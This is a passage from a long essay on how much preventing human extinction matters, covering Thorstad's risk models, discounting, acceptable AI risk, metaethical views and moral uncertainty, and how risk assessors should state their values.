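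A tenth of v is still a great deal, since a century of human life might contain 10 billion lives. Thorstad denies only the claim, made by Bostrom and others, that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable. Bostrom considered a future with a billion people alive at a time for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁶ lives. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸. If we put the same population into Thorstad's model, with a 20 per cent risk in every century, the same reduction is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ / 0.2 = 50 lives. Both calculations give every future life equal weight. The results differ by a factor of 2 million because Bostrom assumes that humanity will have its long future once it avoids this one danger.

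The same correction can change which charity a utilitarian should support. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) re-examines Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of what spending $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes would achieve. On the most favourable of their three models, a year of human life would cost between 13 cents and $5. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and that the spending would make every century safer. Thorstad limits the benefit to this century and adds the risk of extinction from other causes. If the total risk is 20 per cent a century, a year of life costs $250 to $1,000, compared with about $100 through the best health charities. If the total risk is 1 per cent, it costs $13 to $50, which makes biosecurity cheaper again.

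### Whether the risk will fall

Thorstad's result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk never changes. Many people who think the risk is high now also think we are in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if we survive it. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and the next, and 0.1 per cent in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises our chance of surviving the century by 2 percentage points. If we survive this century, we have an 80 per cent chance of getting through the next one to a future worth 999v. The cut is therefore worth about 0.02 × 0.8 × 999v = 16v, or 160 times its value in the simple model.

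| Length of the dangerous period | Risk falls to 1% a century | Risk falls to 0.1% | Risk falls to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Prevention therefore has enormous value only if the danger passes soon and the risk then falls very low. Thorstad doubts that this will happen. People who fear extinction mostly fear it from powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Colonies on other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at only 1 in 10,000, out of a total risk of 1 in 6. A hostile AI that controlled the Earth could probably destroy a small colony on Mars too.

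*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that some dangers come only once. An asteroid may strike in any century, but humanity will invent superintelligent AI at most once, and the danger may largely disappear if we survive it. A friendly superintelligence might even protect us from all other dangers. Thorstad had set this possibility aside in a footnote as too complicated for one paper, although AI is the largest single risk on Ord's list.

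The essay's other main objection is that we aren't sure what the risk will be, and averaging over the possibilities favours the optimistic ones. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the true rate was at most a tenth of Stern's, which would raise the chance to at least 37 per cent. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18 per cent, which is half of Ng's figure but about 4,000 times Stern's.

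The essay suggests a 5 or 10 per cent probability that something will make humanity safe for the long term. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk will fall to 0.01 per cent a century after two centuries, and a 95 per cent chance that it will stay at 20 per cent for ever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth

(0.05 × 160v) + (0.95 × 0.1v) ≈ 8v,

or about 80 times what the simple model gives. A commenter asked why the figure should be 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50. The essay's author replied that it was a subjective judgement, but was fairly confident that 0.5 per cent was too low. Even 0.5 per cent would make the cut worth 0.9v, nine times as much as in the simple model. The objection succeeds against anyone who treats a constant risk as certain, though it leaves the size of the answer resting on a credence that nobody can check.

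### Discounting the future

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of a life today, and a life in 500 years counts for less than a two-millionth. With this discounting, future generations add very little to the case against extinction, however many people they contain.

Whether discounting the future is a value judgement depends on the reason for it. Someone who cares less about people merely because they will live later is making a value judgement, and many philosophers think it is a mistake. But we may also discount the future because it might not happen, as Thorstad's simple model does, and that is a matter of probability.

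Growiec and Prettner (2025) separate the risk of one's own death from the risk of extinction in *The Paradox of Doom*. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of dying in a given year and humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out, a selfish person discounts the future at about 1.1 per cent a year, because either event would end their enjoyment. Someone who cares equally about their descendants, in a family of constant size, discounts at only 0.1 per cent, because children replace family members who die, whereas extinction would leave no one to replace them.

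If the altruist comes to believe that the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, a benefit a century away counts for 37 per cent of its full value, down from 90 per cent. Growiec and Prettner call it a paradox that people who learn that extinction is likely have less reason to invest in the future, including in its safety. They allow an exception for measures that people expect to lower the risk, which are the measures at issue here. A higher risk makes the future worth less, but it also means there is more risk to remove. In Thorstad's model, these two effects cancel exactly when a measure removes a fixed fraction of this century's risk.

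### Accepting some risk for benefits now

Preventing extinction may also mean giving up a technology that would help people now alive. Suppose advanced AI would either kill everyone at once or cure enough diseases to raise everybody's remaining life from 40 years to 80. If only those years matter, the gamble breaks even at a 50 per cent risk of extinction, since half of 80 is 40. A total utilitarian who expects a long and safe future would refuse at a far lower risk, because humanity could wait and build the technology more carefully. Jones reports that he also found, in earlier work, that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI lowered death rates. People who count only the present generation can therefore support heavy spending on safety and still accept more danger than those who count future people.

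If the benefit is wealth instead of longer life, the answer depends on how much getting ever richer improves people's lives. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a planner who must choose between ordinary growth without advanced AI and very fast growth with it. Let W₀ be the value of the first future and W₁ the value of the second if humanity survives. The planner will accept an immediate risk of extinction p as long as (1 − p) × W₁ exceeds W₀, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − W₀/W₁.

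Suppose the economy grows 30 per cent a year with AI and the discount rate is 3 per cent. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 45 per cent. If the benefit of extra income shrinks somewhat faster than that, the limit is 0.28 per cent, and if it shrinks faster still, about 0.001 per cent. If it shrinks more slowly than in the first case, the planner should accept any risk short of certainty.

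Greater patience can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 per cent raises it from 34 to 88 per cent in the first case, but lowers it from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent in the second. Growiec and Prettner prefer the stricter assumptions because studies of individual behaviour mostly support them. But they warn that people's attitude to their own income may be a poor guide to what risks humanity should take. The choice is partly a moral judgement about how much it matters that comfortable people become far richer.

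### One programme at different prices

We can compare several of these views on one scale by applying each to a hypothetical programme that costs $400 billion and cuts this century's probability of extinction from 20 per cent to 19.9 per cent. The last two rows of the table assume 10 billion lives a century and count adding a life as equal to saving one.

| Who counts, and what happens to the risk later | Expected lives | Cost per life |
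|---|---|---|
| Americans now alive | 330,000 | $1.2 million |
| Everyone now alive | 8 million | $50,000 |
| Present and future people; the risk stays at 20% a century | 50 million | $8,000 |
| Present and future people; the risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries | 80 billion | $5 |

An American regulator who will pay $10 million to save a life should fund the programme in every row. This ranking would change if the programme turned out not to work, but it holds under very different values. Even an antinatalist who objects to killing living people could accept the second row.

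The comparison with health charities depends much more on one's ethics. Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save a life from malaria. That price would not hold if $400 billion were spent on bed nets, but in each of the first three rows the first few million dollars would do more good spent on bed nets than on the programme. In the last row the programme is 1,000 times better than bed nets. Someone who values humanity's continuation for its own sake, and otherwise counts only people now alive, would prefer the programme only if they thought the end of humanity was at least as bad as 72 billion further deaths. Discounting future lives at 3 per cent a year would bring the result in the last row most of the way back to that in the second.

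Adding every future person, as the third row does, lowers the price in the second row by a factor of about six. The fourth row lowers it by a further factor of 1,600 by changing only the forecast of how dangerous later centuries will be. A total utilitarian with no opinion about that forecast therefore cannot yet say whether preventing extinction should come before buying bed nets.

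## If importance depends on values, is it a matter of opinion?

The weighing argument concludes that, because people rank extinction by their values and their values differ, the importance of extinction is partly subjective. The same inference fails in other subjects. Ranking rocks by age requires beliefs about geology, and people disagree about geology, with some thinking the Earth is a few thousand years old. It doesn't follow that the age of a rock is partly subjective, because some of these beliefs are false.

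The weighing argument's conclusion follows only if we add the premise that no values are correct independently of what people care about. This premise belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. Limited budgets and differing priorities don't support the premise, so someone who thinks importance is subjective has to argue for it separately.

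### Relative claims that are not matters of opinion

A bar of dark chocolate can poison a small dog and leave its owner unharmed. Whether chocolate is poisonous therefore depends on who eats it, but whether this bar would poison this dog is not a matter of opinion. Claims about importance can work the same way. If lives that a government is certain to save count double, the medical programme Y beats the extinction programme X by 10 million to 8 million. Even someone who thinks the double weight is absurd can check this.

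People ask which weights a government ought to use, without meaning relative to any particular person or group. Relativists about morality think this makes no more sense than asking whether chocolate is poisonous without having any particular body in mind, which nobody does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral subjectivism versus moral relativism*, they hold that a moral claim is true only relative to some individual or group, so "Stealing is wrong" could be true when John says it and false when Jenny does.

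Even if importance varied from person to person, that would not make morality subjective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that different castes have different duties as a fact about the universe. One might similarly think that a health minister has more reason to save patients and that the head of a United Nations agency has more reason to prevent extinction. Importance would then vary with a person's job but not with their attitudes.

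Something can depend on people's attitudes without being a matter of opinion. The price of a diamond depends on what people will pay, but a jeweller who thinks a $1,000 diamond is worth $10 is wrong. Similarly, if the importance of extinction depended on what a whole society cared about, one member of that society could be wrong about how important it is.

Most harms involve minds, which can also make their badness seem like a matter of opinion. A dentist's drill hurts only because the patient can feel it, but the pain is no less bad if the dentist doesn't care. Extinction may likewise be bad because of what its victims would suffer or lose, but that doesn't make its badness depend on the attitudes of whoever is judging it.

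### The indifferent minister

Suppose a minister knows all the relevant facts about extinction, including how many people would die and what lives their descendants might have had. He does not care whether it happens, and says that it doesn't matter. Metaethical views disagree about whether he has made a mistake.

| View | Is the minister mistaken? |
|---|---|
| Moral realism | Yes, if extinction in fact matters |
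| Subjectivism | No, if he has described his own attitude correctly |
| Cultural relativism | Yes, if his culture's values give weight to survival |
| Expressivism | People who care about extinction can say so, and they express an attitude when they do |
| Constructivism | Yes, if his other values commit him to caring |
| Error theory | He makes no moral mistake by not caring, but nobody's moral claims about extinction are true |

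Realists and their critics have argued over whether the question makes sense. Parfit (2006), in *Normativity*, retells a story about the Oxford philosopher Richard Hare, whose young Swiss guest read a book by Camus and decided that nothing matters. Hare told him that when we call something important we express concern about it, and that we can always ask whose concern it is. The guest agreed that he was concerned about several things. Hare would find it harder to persuade the minister that extinction matters, because the minister has no concern about it for Hare to point out.

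Hare also asked his readers to imagine two worlds, one with objective values and one without, in which people care about exactly the same things. He could see no difference between them. In *Ethics* (1990), the philosopher J. L. Mackie answers that something validates some of people's concerns in the first world, and nothing does in the second. Parfit instead argues that if intense suffering is bad, this is a necessary truth, like 5 + 3 = 8, so the same suffering would be bad in every possible world. If suffering cannot be bad, there is no possible world in which it is. Hare can find no difference between his two worlds because one of them is impossible. Parfit leaves open which one, so his reply shows that realism is a meaningful view but not that it is true.

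Parfit (2017) wrote in *On What Matters* that what matters most now is how we respond to risks to humanity's survival. On a realist view, this could be true even if nearly everyone ranked other concerns higher. But realism alone doesn't imply it, and a realist who is also an antinatalist would say that Parfit was mistaken.

The philosopher David Enoch's *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)* tries to show that most people are already committed to something like realism, and he doubts that readers who consider themselves relativists or subjectivists really are. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Taking Morality Seriously* describes one of his arguments, which concerns compromise. If two officials want different carpets for their office, they should look for an impartial solution, such as tossing a coin. But if two people find a stray dog, and one wants to look after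 it while the other wants to torture it, the first should not toss a coin. If moral conflicts were only conflicts of preference, a coin toss would be appropriate here too.

An opponent can reply that refusing to compromise over the dog is a moral attitude, which people can hold firmly without believing in moral facts. The argument is also less persuasive for extinction than for torture. Many people would accept a vote between programmes X and Y, perhaps because they think there is no correct answer, or because they are unsure who has it.

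Simple subjectivism has trouble explaining why the officials argue. On this view, "extinction matters a great deal" means "I care a great deal about extinction", and the minister's denial means that he doesn't care. Both statements are true and they don't conflict, so the officials, who seem to be arguing about priorities, are only describing themselves. Under cultural relativism, a person can be wrong, but someone has to decide which culture's values count. The minister may belong to a country that values survival and to a religious group that looks forward to the end of the world. Extinction would also kill the members of every other group, and it is hard to see why his group's values should settle how much their deaths matter.

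Expressivists avoid the first problem. They think moral judgements express attitudes instead of reporting them, so the officials really do clash, as two people do when one cheers and the other boos. Allan Gibbard, an expressivist, reviewed Parfit's *On What Matters* in the *London Review of Books*. Parfit believed that facts about what matters are "non-natural", meaning that observation cannot confirm them, and that without such facts nothing would matter. Gibbard replied that things undoubtedly matter, so if there are no non-natural facts, Parfit was wrong about what mattering is.

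Simon Blackburn goes further with "quasi-realism," his attempt to show that expressivists are entitled to talk as realists do. An expressivist could then say, "Extinction would be bad even if nobody cared about it," and this would express disapproval of extinction even in a world where people don't mind it. So an expressivist could call the minister mistaken and deny that the badness of extinction depends on anyone's attitude.

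Expressivism has two well-known difficulties. First, someone who says "If extinction is bad, governments should spend more on preventing it" hasn't yet disapproved of anything, so expressivists must explain what "extinction is bad" means in that sentence. Second, if expressivists can say everything that realists say, including that some moral facts do not depend on minds, it is hard to say what the two sides still disagree about. The second difficulty is a serious problem for a theory of morality, but it helps officials, because they could argue about extinction in the same words whichever side was right.

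### Values from evolution

Constructivists think that moral truths exist but come from the values people already hold. Sharon Street supports a view of this kind by attacking realism, the view that moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) begins from the claim that evolution has greatly influenced what people value. Realists must explain how this influence relates to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were anywhere near correct. If evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, realists must explain how perceiving them helped anyone to survive. A simpler explanation is that people who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not children matter independently of what anyone thinks.

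Gibbard makes a similar point in a review for the London Review of Books. Carpenters who get geometry wrong spoil their work, so we can see why evolution would produce creatures that get it right. Evolution may also have favoured people who cooperated, but this explanation doesn't require any moral facts for them to have got right.

Realists can answer that natural selection is unlikely to have favoured impartial beliefs, such as the belief that a stranger's well-being matters as much as one's own. It seems even less likely to have favoured concern for people who may live a million years from now. But that concern could still be a by-product of evolution, if people evolved sympathy for those around them and a habit of reasoning consistently, and some then extended that sympathy to people in the distant future for the sake of consistency.

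On Street's view, the minister is mistaken if his indifference conflicts with his other values. Suppose he wants his grandchildren to have long lives and the orchestra he founded to outlast him. Neither can happen if humanity dies out next year, so he has overlooked reasons to care about extinction. If he valued nothing that depended on humanity's survival, he would not be mistaken. But Christine Korsgaard, a constructivist in the tradition of Kant, argues that anyone who values anything must also value humanity, by which she means the capacity to choose one's own ends. Respect for people who have that capacity would rule out killing them, but it doesn't obviously require that there always be more such people.

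### If no moral claim is true

Error theorists agree with realists that when people call something wrong, they mean that everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever that person wants. But error theorists argue that no such reasons exist, so every moral claim of this kind is untrue. Mackie, who coined the name, thought that objective values would be too strange to believe in.

On this view, the weighing argument's conclusion is false, at least if "importance" means moral importance. Extinction would have no moral importance at all, rather than being important relative to one person's values and unimportant relative to another's. The same would be true of saving 5 million patients, so this view does little to help the minister. An error theorist who says "extinction is not morally wrong" doesn't mean that it is morally permissible, just as someone who denies that unicorns have blue horns need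 not think the horns are some other colour.

Error theorists can still want humanity to survive and spend money to protect it. Many of them accept that people have reasons that depend on their own aims. Some, called abolitionists, would largely give up moral language, and others, called fictionalists, would keep it as a useful fiction. If everybody stopped calling extinction wrong, the officials would have to discuss what they and the public want, but much of their debate would stay the same.

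### What disagreement shows

A common argument for attitude-dependence appeals to moral disagreement. Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, which reposts a column by the philosopher Peter Singer, presents it as a major objection to objectivism: people disagree deeply about right and wrong, even philosophers whom nobody could call ignorant or confused.

Disagreement alone doesn't make a question a matter of opinion. Forecasters in the persuasion tournament argued for months without agreeing on the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, but whether anyone is alive in 2100 is a question of fact that somebody could settle by counting the survivors. It is hard to imagine an observation that would settle whether people who are never born count as a loss.

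The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two features of moral argument that seem to fit a disagreement in attitudes better than one in beliefs: it is often heated and never ends, and people are reluctant to defer to moral experts. A minister can reasonably trust a physicist who says strangelets are harmless, but it would seem odd if he spent billions on preventing extinction only because a philosopher told him that future people matter. This may only show that we have no reliable way to identify moral experts, since philosophers have nothing like physicists' record of successful predictions.

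A better test is whether people would still disagree if they knew all the facts and reasoned well. In a passage that the London Review of Books quotes, Parfit claims that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the other relevant facts, shared the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from "any distorting influence".

Reflection may change people's minds without bringing them into agreement. In the surveys by Schubert and colleagues, a reminder of the long-term consequences led more people to find extinction uniquely bad, but the public remained divided. Philosophers who have spent years on the subject also disagree about whether to count future lives, and neither side is likely to have overlooked a fact that the other knows.

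Parfit tried to show that even the major rival moral theories converge. Suppose five girls are stranded on one rock and a sixth is alone on another, and a rescuer can reach only one rock. A utilitarian would save the five. A follower of Kant might ask which principle everyone could rationally accept. Each of the five could rationally want the rescuer to come to her rock, and Parfit thought the lone girl could also rationally want him to save the five, even though she would die. None of the five could rationally want him to save only the sixth. Saving the five is therefore the only choice everyone could rationally accept, so both theories recommend it.

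Gibbard finds the intuitions behind such arguments "plausible but far from compelling". T. M. Scanlon, whose theory is close to Parfit's, denies that we owe it to the five to rescue them just because there are more of them. The method is also harder to use for extinction, because people who would never be born cannot be asked what they would accept, as the six girls can.

The condition about distorting influences could also make it impossible to test the prediction that people would agree. If the minister knows everything and still doesn't care, a realist can say that something must be distorting his judgement, so we need a way to identify the distortion without assuming that he is wrong about extinction.

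Even if everyone came to rank extinction above every other concern, their agreement would not settle whether its importance is a matter of opinion either. Mackie points out in *Inventing Right and Wrong* that people could all value the same thing even if valuing were merely something that people do. They would then share values, but "intersubjectivity is not objectivity". Nearly everyone likes sweet food, and we explain this by what was good for our ancestors, not by sweetness being objectively delicious. Street's argument suggests a similar explanation for shared moral values. A member of the public in the *Discussion Thread* of the *Existential Choices Debate Week* thought that most people have a strong drive to perpetuate humanity. If so, evolution could explain that drive whether or not humanity ought to continue.

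### Whether probability has the same problem

Some realists reply that the case against objective values would also rule out too much else. *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains the general strategy, which is to argue that if morality relies on strange facts, so do other subjects that nobody wants to give up. The usual example is the set of standards by which we judge evidence.

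1. If the importance of extinction is attitude-dependent, this is because no standard can tell people what they ought to do regardless of what they care about.
2. Standards of evidence tell people what they ought to believe, regardless of what they care about.
3. If no standard can have this kind of authority over action, none can have it over belief.
4. So if the importance of extinction is attitude-dependent, what we ought to believe about its probability is attitude-dependent too.

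Suppose a man sees that a dam has stood for fifty years and concludes, because he likes surprises, that it will certainly collapse tomorrow. We want to say that he ought not to believe this, even if he doesn't care about believing what the evidence supports. But this "ought" seems as strange as the one in "the minister ought to care". Parfit (2011), in *On what matters*, drew the extreme conclusion that if there were no truths of this kind, "there would be nothing that we ought to believe".

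A Harvard course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out the same response to Street. If her argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief, and the idea that reasons for belief depend on our attitudes is "crazy talk". If this response succeeds, anyone who uses such arguments to show that importance is subjective must either give them up or call the probability of extinction subjective too. The second option contradicts the weighing argument's first premise, that the evidence supports the same probability of extinction whatever people care about.

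One answer is that one of the two kinds of standard could be objective even if the other is not. Evidence may support a claim through a relation between the two, much as two premises can entail a third statement. Fifty safe years would then be evidence against a collapse whether or not anyone ought to pay attention to that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that someone who thinks reasons for action depend on our aims does not obviously have to think the same about reasons for belief.

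Other error theorists accept the comparison. *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018) discusses the "Parity Premise" that if moral reasons have this special authority, reasons for belief have it too. Someone who accepts the premise and still rejects moral reasons has to say that we have no reason to believe anything, including the error theory. Critics call this self-defeating, but a theory can be true and supported by the evidence even if there is no further fact that people ought to believe it.

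The first answer works well for the dam, because almost everyone agrees on what fifty safe years show. With extinction, people disagree about the standards of evidence. Estimates of doom from AI, for instance, can depend heavily on how many unknown ways of surviving a forecaster allows for. If there is no fact about which allowance is more reasonable, the probability does depend partly on the forecaster's attitudes. But those attitudes would be about evidence, such as how far to trust a long argument about an unprecedented event. Two forecasters could differ on that and still agree about how bad extinction would be. So even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't show that the probability depends on moral values.

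### Not knowing how much extinction matters

People who doubt their own values may simply not know the right answer, though they often conclude that there isn't one. Another participant in the *Discussion Thread* treated their doubt as this kind of uncertainty. They observed that visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably seem bad to them today, and they were uncomfortable shaping the future beyond making sure that there is one. They thought that most moral frameworks, though not all, recommend reducing the risk of extinction. Somebody replied that this argument undermines itself, because if every generation's plans turn out badly, the future may be bad and there is less reason to preserve it. The participant could answer that people who survive can still correct their mistakes.

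Moral uncertainty can be handled in the same way as uncertainty about facts, by giving each view a credence. Suppose an official is 90 per cent confident that she should count only people now alive and give certain rescues double weight. On that view, X scores 8 million and Y scores 10 million. She gives the remaining 10 per cent to the view that 80 billion future people count equally, on which X scores 88 million and Y scores 5 million. The averages, in millions, are

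X: (0.9 × 8) + (0.1 × 88) = 16

Y: (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 5) = 9.5.

She should therefore fund X, even though she thinks Y is very probably better. X comes out ahead whenever her credence in the second view is above about 2.4 per cent.

Adding a third view can reverse the result. Suppose she also gives 10 per cent credence to the view that the 80 billion future lives would be bad, by as much as most people hope they would be good, and lowers her credence in the first view to 80 per cent. X then scores −72 million on the third view. Its average across all three views is 8 million, which is below Y's average of 9 million.

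The method also assumes that we can measure different moral views on one scale, but neither of the official's views includes a rate for converting its units into the other's. She could have expressed her first view by counting certain rescues once and uncertain ones half. Y would still score a quarter more than X, so her opinion of the two would be the same, but the scores would fall to 4 million for X and 5 million for Y. X would then win whenever her credence in the second view was above 1.2 per cent, half the earlier figure.

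Views with enormous stakes also tend to dominate the decision. If there were 8 trillion future people instead of 80 billion, a credence of 1 in 4,000 in the second view would be enough to favour X under the original weights. This resembles Pascal's mugging, with an unlikely moral theory instead of an unlikely disaster. The official could avoid the problem by acting on the view she finds most probable. But she would then choose Y even if she were only 51 per cent confident in the first view and an error would lead to the loss of billions of lives.

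Realists can easily make sense of this uncertainty, because they think there is a fact for the official to be unsure about. A constructivist can be unsure what her own values imply, and a cultural relativist can be unsure what her culture values. Expressivists have more to explain, since it isn't obvious what it means to be 10 per cent confident in an attitude.

The official might also suspect that the error theory is true and nothing matters. If she gives it a credence of 50 per cent and halves her original credences in the other two views, the averages for X and Y fall to 8 million and 4.75 million, because both programmes score zero on the error theory. X is still ahead by the same ratio. The error theory gives her no reason to prefer either programme, so her choice depends entirely on the other two views.

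## Who should choose the values, and how should an estimate show them?

The official who averaged over several moral views used her own credences to decide for other people. A colleague with different credences could have funded Y given the same figures. Governments can't wait until everyone agrees about values, so somebody has to choose which values to use, and readers of an estimate need to be able to tell which ones were chosen.

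### Scientists assess and officials decide

In the 1970s, American regulators faced bitter disputes over asbestos, saccharin and other suspected causes of cancer, and Congress asked for a study of whether to separate scientific assessment from policy. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) defined risk assessment as using facts to work out how a hazard affects health, and risk management as choosing what to do about it, which also involves costs, politics and public concerns. The report recommended that agencies keep the two clearly distinct, but it advised against giving assessment to a separate organisation, which would respond more slowly to regulators and know no more about the hazards.

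The committee also accepted that assessors make some policy choices, such as how to infer the effects of small doses from those of large ones. The National Research Council proposed uniform guidelines to settle such choices in advance, with exceptions for unusual evidence. A guideline on colliders might have specified whether iron nuclei could stand in for gold. Assessors could not then have picked the assumption that gave the more convenient bound, though the guideline's writers would still have had to choose one.

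According to the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996), agencies had come to separate risk assessment too strictly from risk management, and scientists often answered questions that other people were not asking. For example, the American government had spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive waste might leak from a permanent store under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Opponents thought it unfair to put the waste in a region with no nuclear power plants, and nobody had made a convincing case that the country needed a permanent store yet. A better estimate of leakage would not have helped with either problem.

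The National Academies describe a similar dispute in Chester, Pennsylvania, a poor city that already had two oil refineries and a rubbish incinerator. State officials planned to assess only the pollution that a proposed plant would add. The city objected that its residents already bore more than their share of pollution, and the regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to study their total exposure instead.

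Better analysis can't settle how to weigh the results either. The National Academies compare a 30 per cent lifetime risk of cancer to one person with a 15 per cent risk to each of two people. Both amount to 0.3 expected cancers, and further measurement can't show which is worse.

The 1996 committee recommended alternating between analysis, in which experts answer factual questions, and deliberation, in which officials, experts and affected people discuss what to study and what the results mean. In 1992 and 1993, negotiators tried to agree on limits for the by-products of chlorine in drinking water. They soon found they knew too little about the germs in untreated water to say how dangerous using less chlorine would be. They settled on provisional limits and a second rule that made large suppliers collect the missing data.

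But the committee kept the distinction between assessment and management for some purposes, because it protects scientists from political pressure and separates the size of a risk from the cost of dealing with it. Helgeson, Parker and Tuana take a similar view in *How uncertainty interacts with ethical values in climate change research*. They accept that science predicts consequences and ethics evaluates them, but think this picture can make the two activities look more separate than they are.

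The best objection to dividing the work between assessors and officials is that officials get involved too late. If assessors have studied only extinction, an official who also fears a permanent dictatorship has no estimate of that risk to use. But officials can help choose the event and the measure of loss before the study begins, without having any say in the probability.

### Asking the public

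Officials may not share the public's values. Cremer and Kemp want surveys of what people think, a more varied group of researchers, and assemblies in which citizens from around the world discuss the futures they prefer. They also want ordinary citizens to approve policies for reducing extreme risks, since they will bear those risks.

One of Cremer and Kemp's reasons is that small groups of experts may recommend dangerous remedies. Nick Bostrom has suggested that if a new technology let individuals destroy civilisation, the world would need measures including constant surveillance, possibly with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear. Cremer and Kemp fear that a government could use such ideas to justify tyranny, and they think a diverse public would be much less likely to accept extreme sacrifices for an abstract calculation.

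They also argue that diverse groups reason better than narrow ones, and cite models in which varied problem-solvers outperform more able but similar ones. This is a reason to consult more people about facts, but it doesn't show whose values are right. A group that is good at finding the cheapest way to prevent an epidemic may still disagree about whether future people count morally.

People who don't exist yet can't vote, so a majority of living voters may neglect them. Voters who cared only about their own lifespans could rationally accept a large risk of extinction from AI if it might also double their remaining years. Cremer and Kemp reply that citizens are usually more cautious than their governments. For example, citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping new policies, and surveys find little support for using nuclear weapons. But climate change and nuclear war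 also threaten the voters themselves, so these examples are weak evidence of what voters would do for people born in a thousand years.

Deliberation might help, since a simple reminder of the long-term consequences changed some people's answers in surveys. An assembly could also appoint members to speak for future generations. It would then have to decide how many votes to give them and whether people lose anything by never being born, which is one of the moral questions that already divided the living members.

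A vote would not satisfy everyone who cares about legitimacy either. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting freedom based on controversial beliefs, and a belief can be controversial even if 60 per cent of voters hold it.

The philosopher Kristen Intemann argues that scientists may use moral and political values in building a model if doing so serves aims the public has endorsed democratically. For example, adjusting a climate model to predict the long-run distribution of tropical rain can make it worse at predicting changes over a few weeks. If people in a region mainly want warning of monsoons, modellers have good reason to favour short-term accuracy. That aim would not justify discarding a forecast because it would alarm people, since doing so would make the model less accurate and leave the region less prepared.

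Intemann's approach allows scientists to make value judgements even when they could avoid them. Betz would have scientists weaken a claim until it is almost beyond doubt, but Intemann's approach allows a more informative claim if the public needs one. The public might ask extinction researchers to concentrate on worst cases, and the researchers could do so without exaggerating how likely those cases are.

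It is harder to say when the public has endorsed an aim. Korf, in *Respecting Public Investment in Science Through Criteria for Legitimate Non-Epistemic Value Influence*, considers four interpretations of democratic endorsement and finds problems with all of them. Endorsement is even harder to establish when the risk is extinction, because extinction would affect everyone. A majority of Americans could endorse an aim on behalf of their country's 330 million people, but that is only about 4 per cent of those at risk.

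### Disclosing values

Experts could instead use their own values and state them, as Rudner recommended. In its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, the IPCC acknowledged that social values are implicit in many of the choices scientists make when they produce, assess and communicate climate information. This is more candid than claiming to have no values, but readers can't tell from a general acknowledgement whether the values raised or lowered a particular figure, or by how much.

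Disclosure may also lower trust. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) describes two online experiments about a scientist who publicly acknowledges values. The scientist assessed the state of the science in one experiment and recommended a policy in the other. The researchers varied whether the scientist's conclusion fitted those values. Nautilus reports that disclosure did not make the scientist more credible than one who expressed no preference for particular values, and sometimes reduced the scientist's credibility. The effect depended partly on whether the participant shared the scientist's values.

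When researchers repeated the work, they did not find that scientists generally lost trust by disclosing their values or gained it by sharing participants' values. The scientist's conclusion about whether a chemical was harmful may have mattered more, and participants may have found a scientist who valued public health more trustworthy. So we don't know that honesty about values reduces trust in scientists. Even if it does, hiding a value judgement that affects an estimate would make people trust the estimate more than they should.

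A more serious objection to disclosing values is that readers may not be able to use the information. Suppose an assessor gives a 1 in 10,000 probability of extinction from an experiment and adds that she considers extinction far worse than any delay to science. Readers can't tell whether she raised her figure out of caution or only asked for better evidence. She would help them more by writing, "I assumed that the safety argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed; at 1 in 1,000, my figure would be ten times lower." Readers would then know what she assumed and how it affected her figure, whether the assumption came from her values or her intuition.

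### Reporting several sets of values

Jeffrey's scientists report only probabilities, but assessors can also work out what to do under several sets of values. Readers who reject the assessor's values then don't have to redo the work.

However, the number of results grows quickly. Three definitions of catastrophe, four measures of loss and five forecasts of the risk in later centuries give 60 results. Someone has to choose which to print, and readers will reasonably distrust a report that leaves out their view. An official who faces 60 results can also pick the one that supports what she already wanted to do.

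An assessor who has to call an experiment safe or unsafe can report how many times worse a missed disaster must be than a false alarm for her verdict to change. That number is more useful than a list of verdicts because it covers every possible ratio, so nobody has to choose a few ratios to print. But the method works only for values that the assessor can identify and vary, which Winsberg thinks nobody can do for climate models.

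### Acceptable risk in rules for AI

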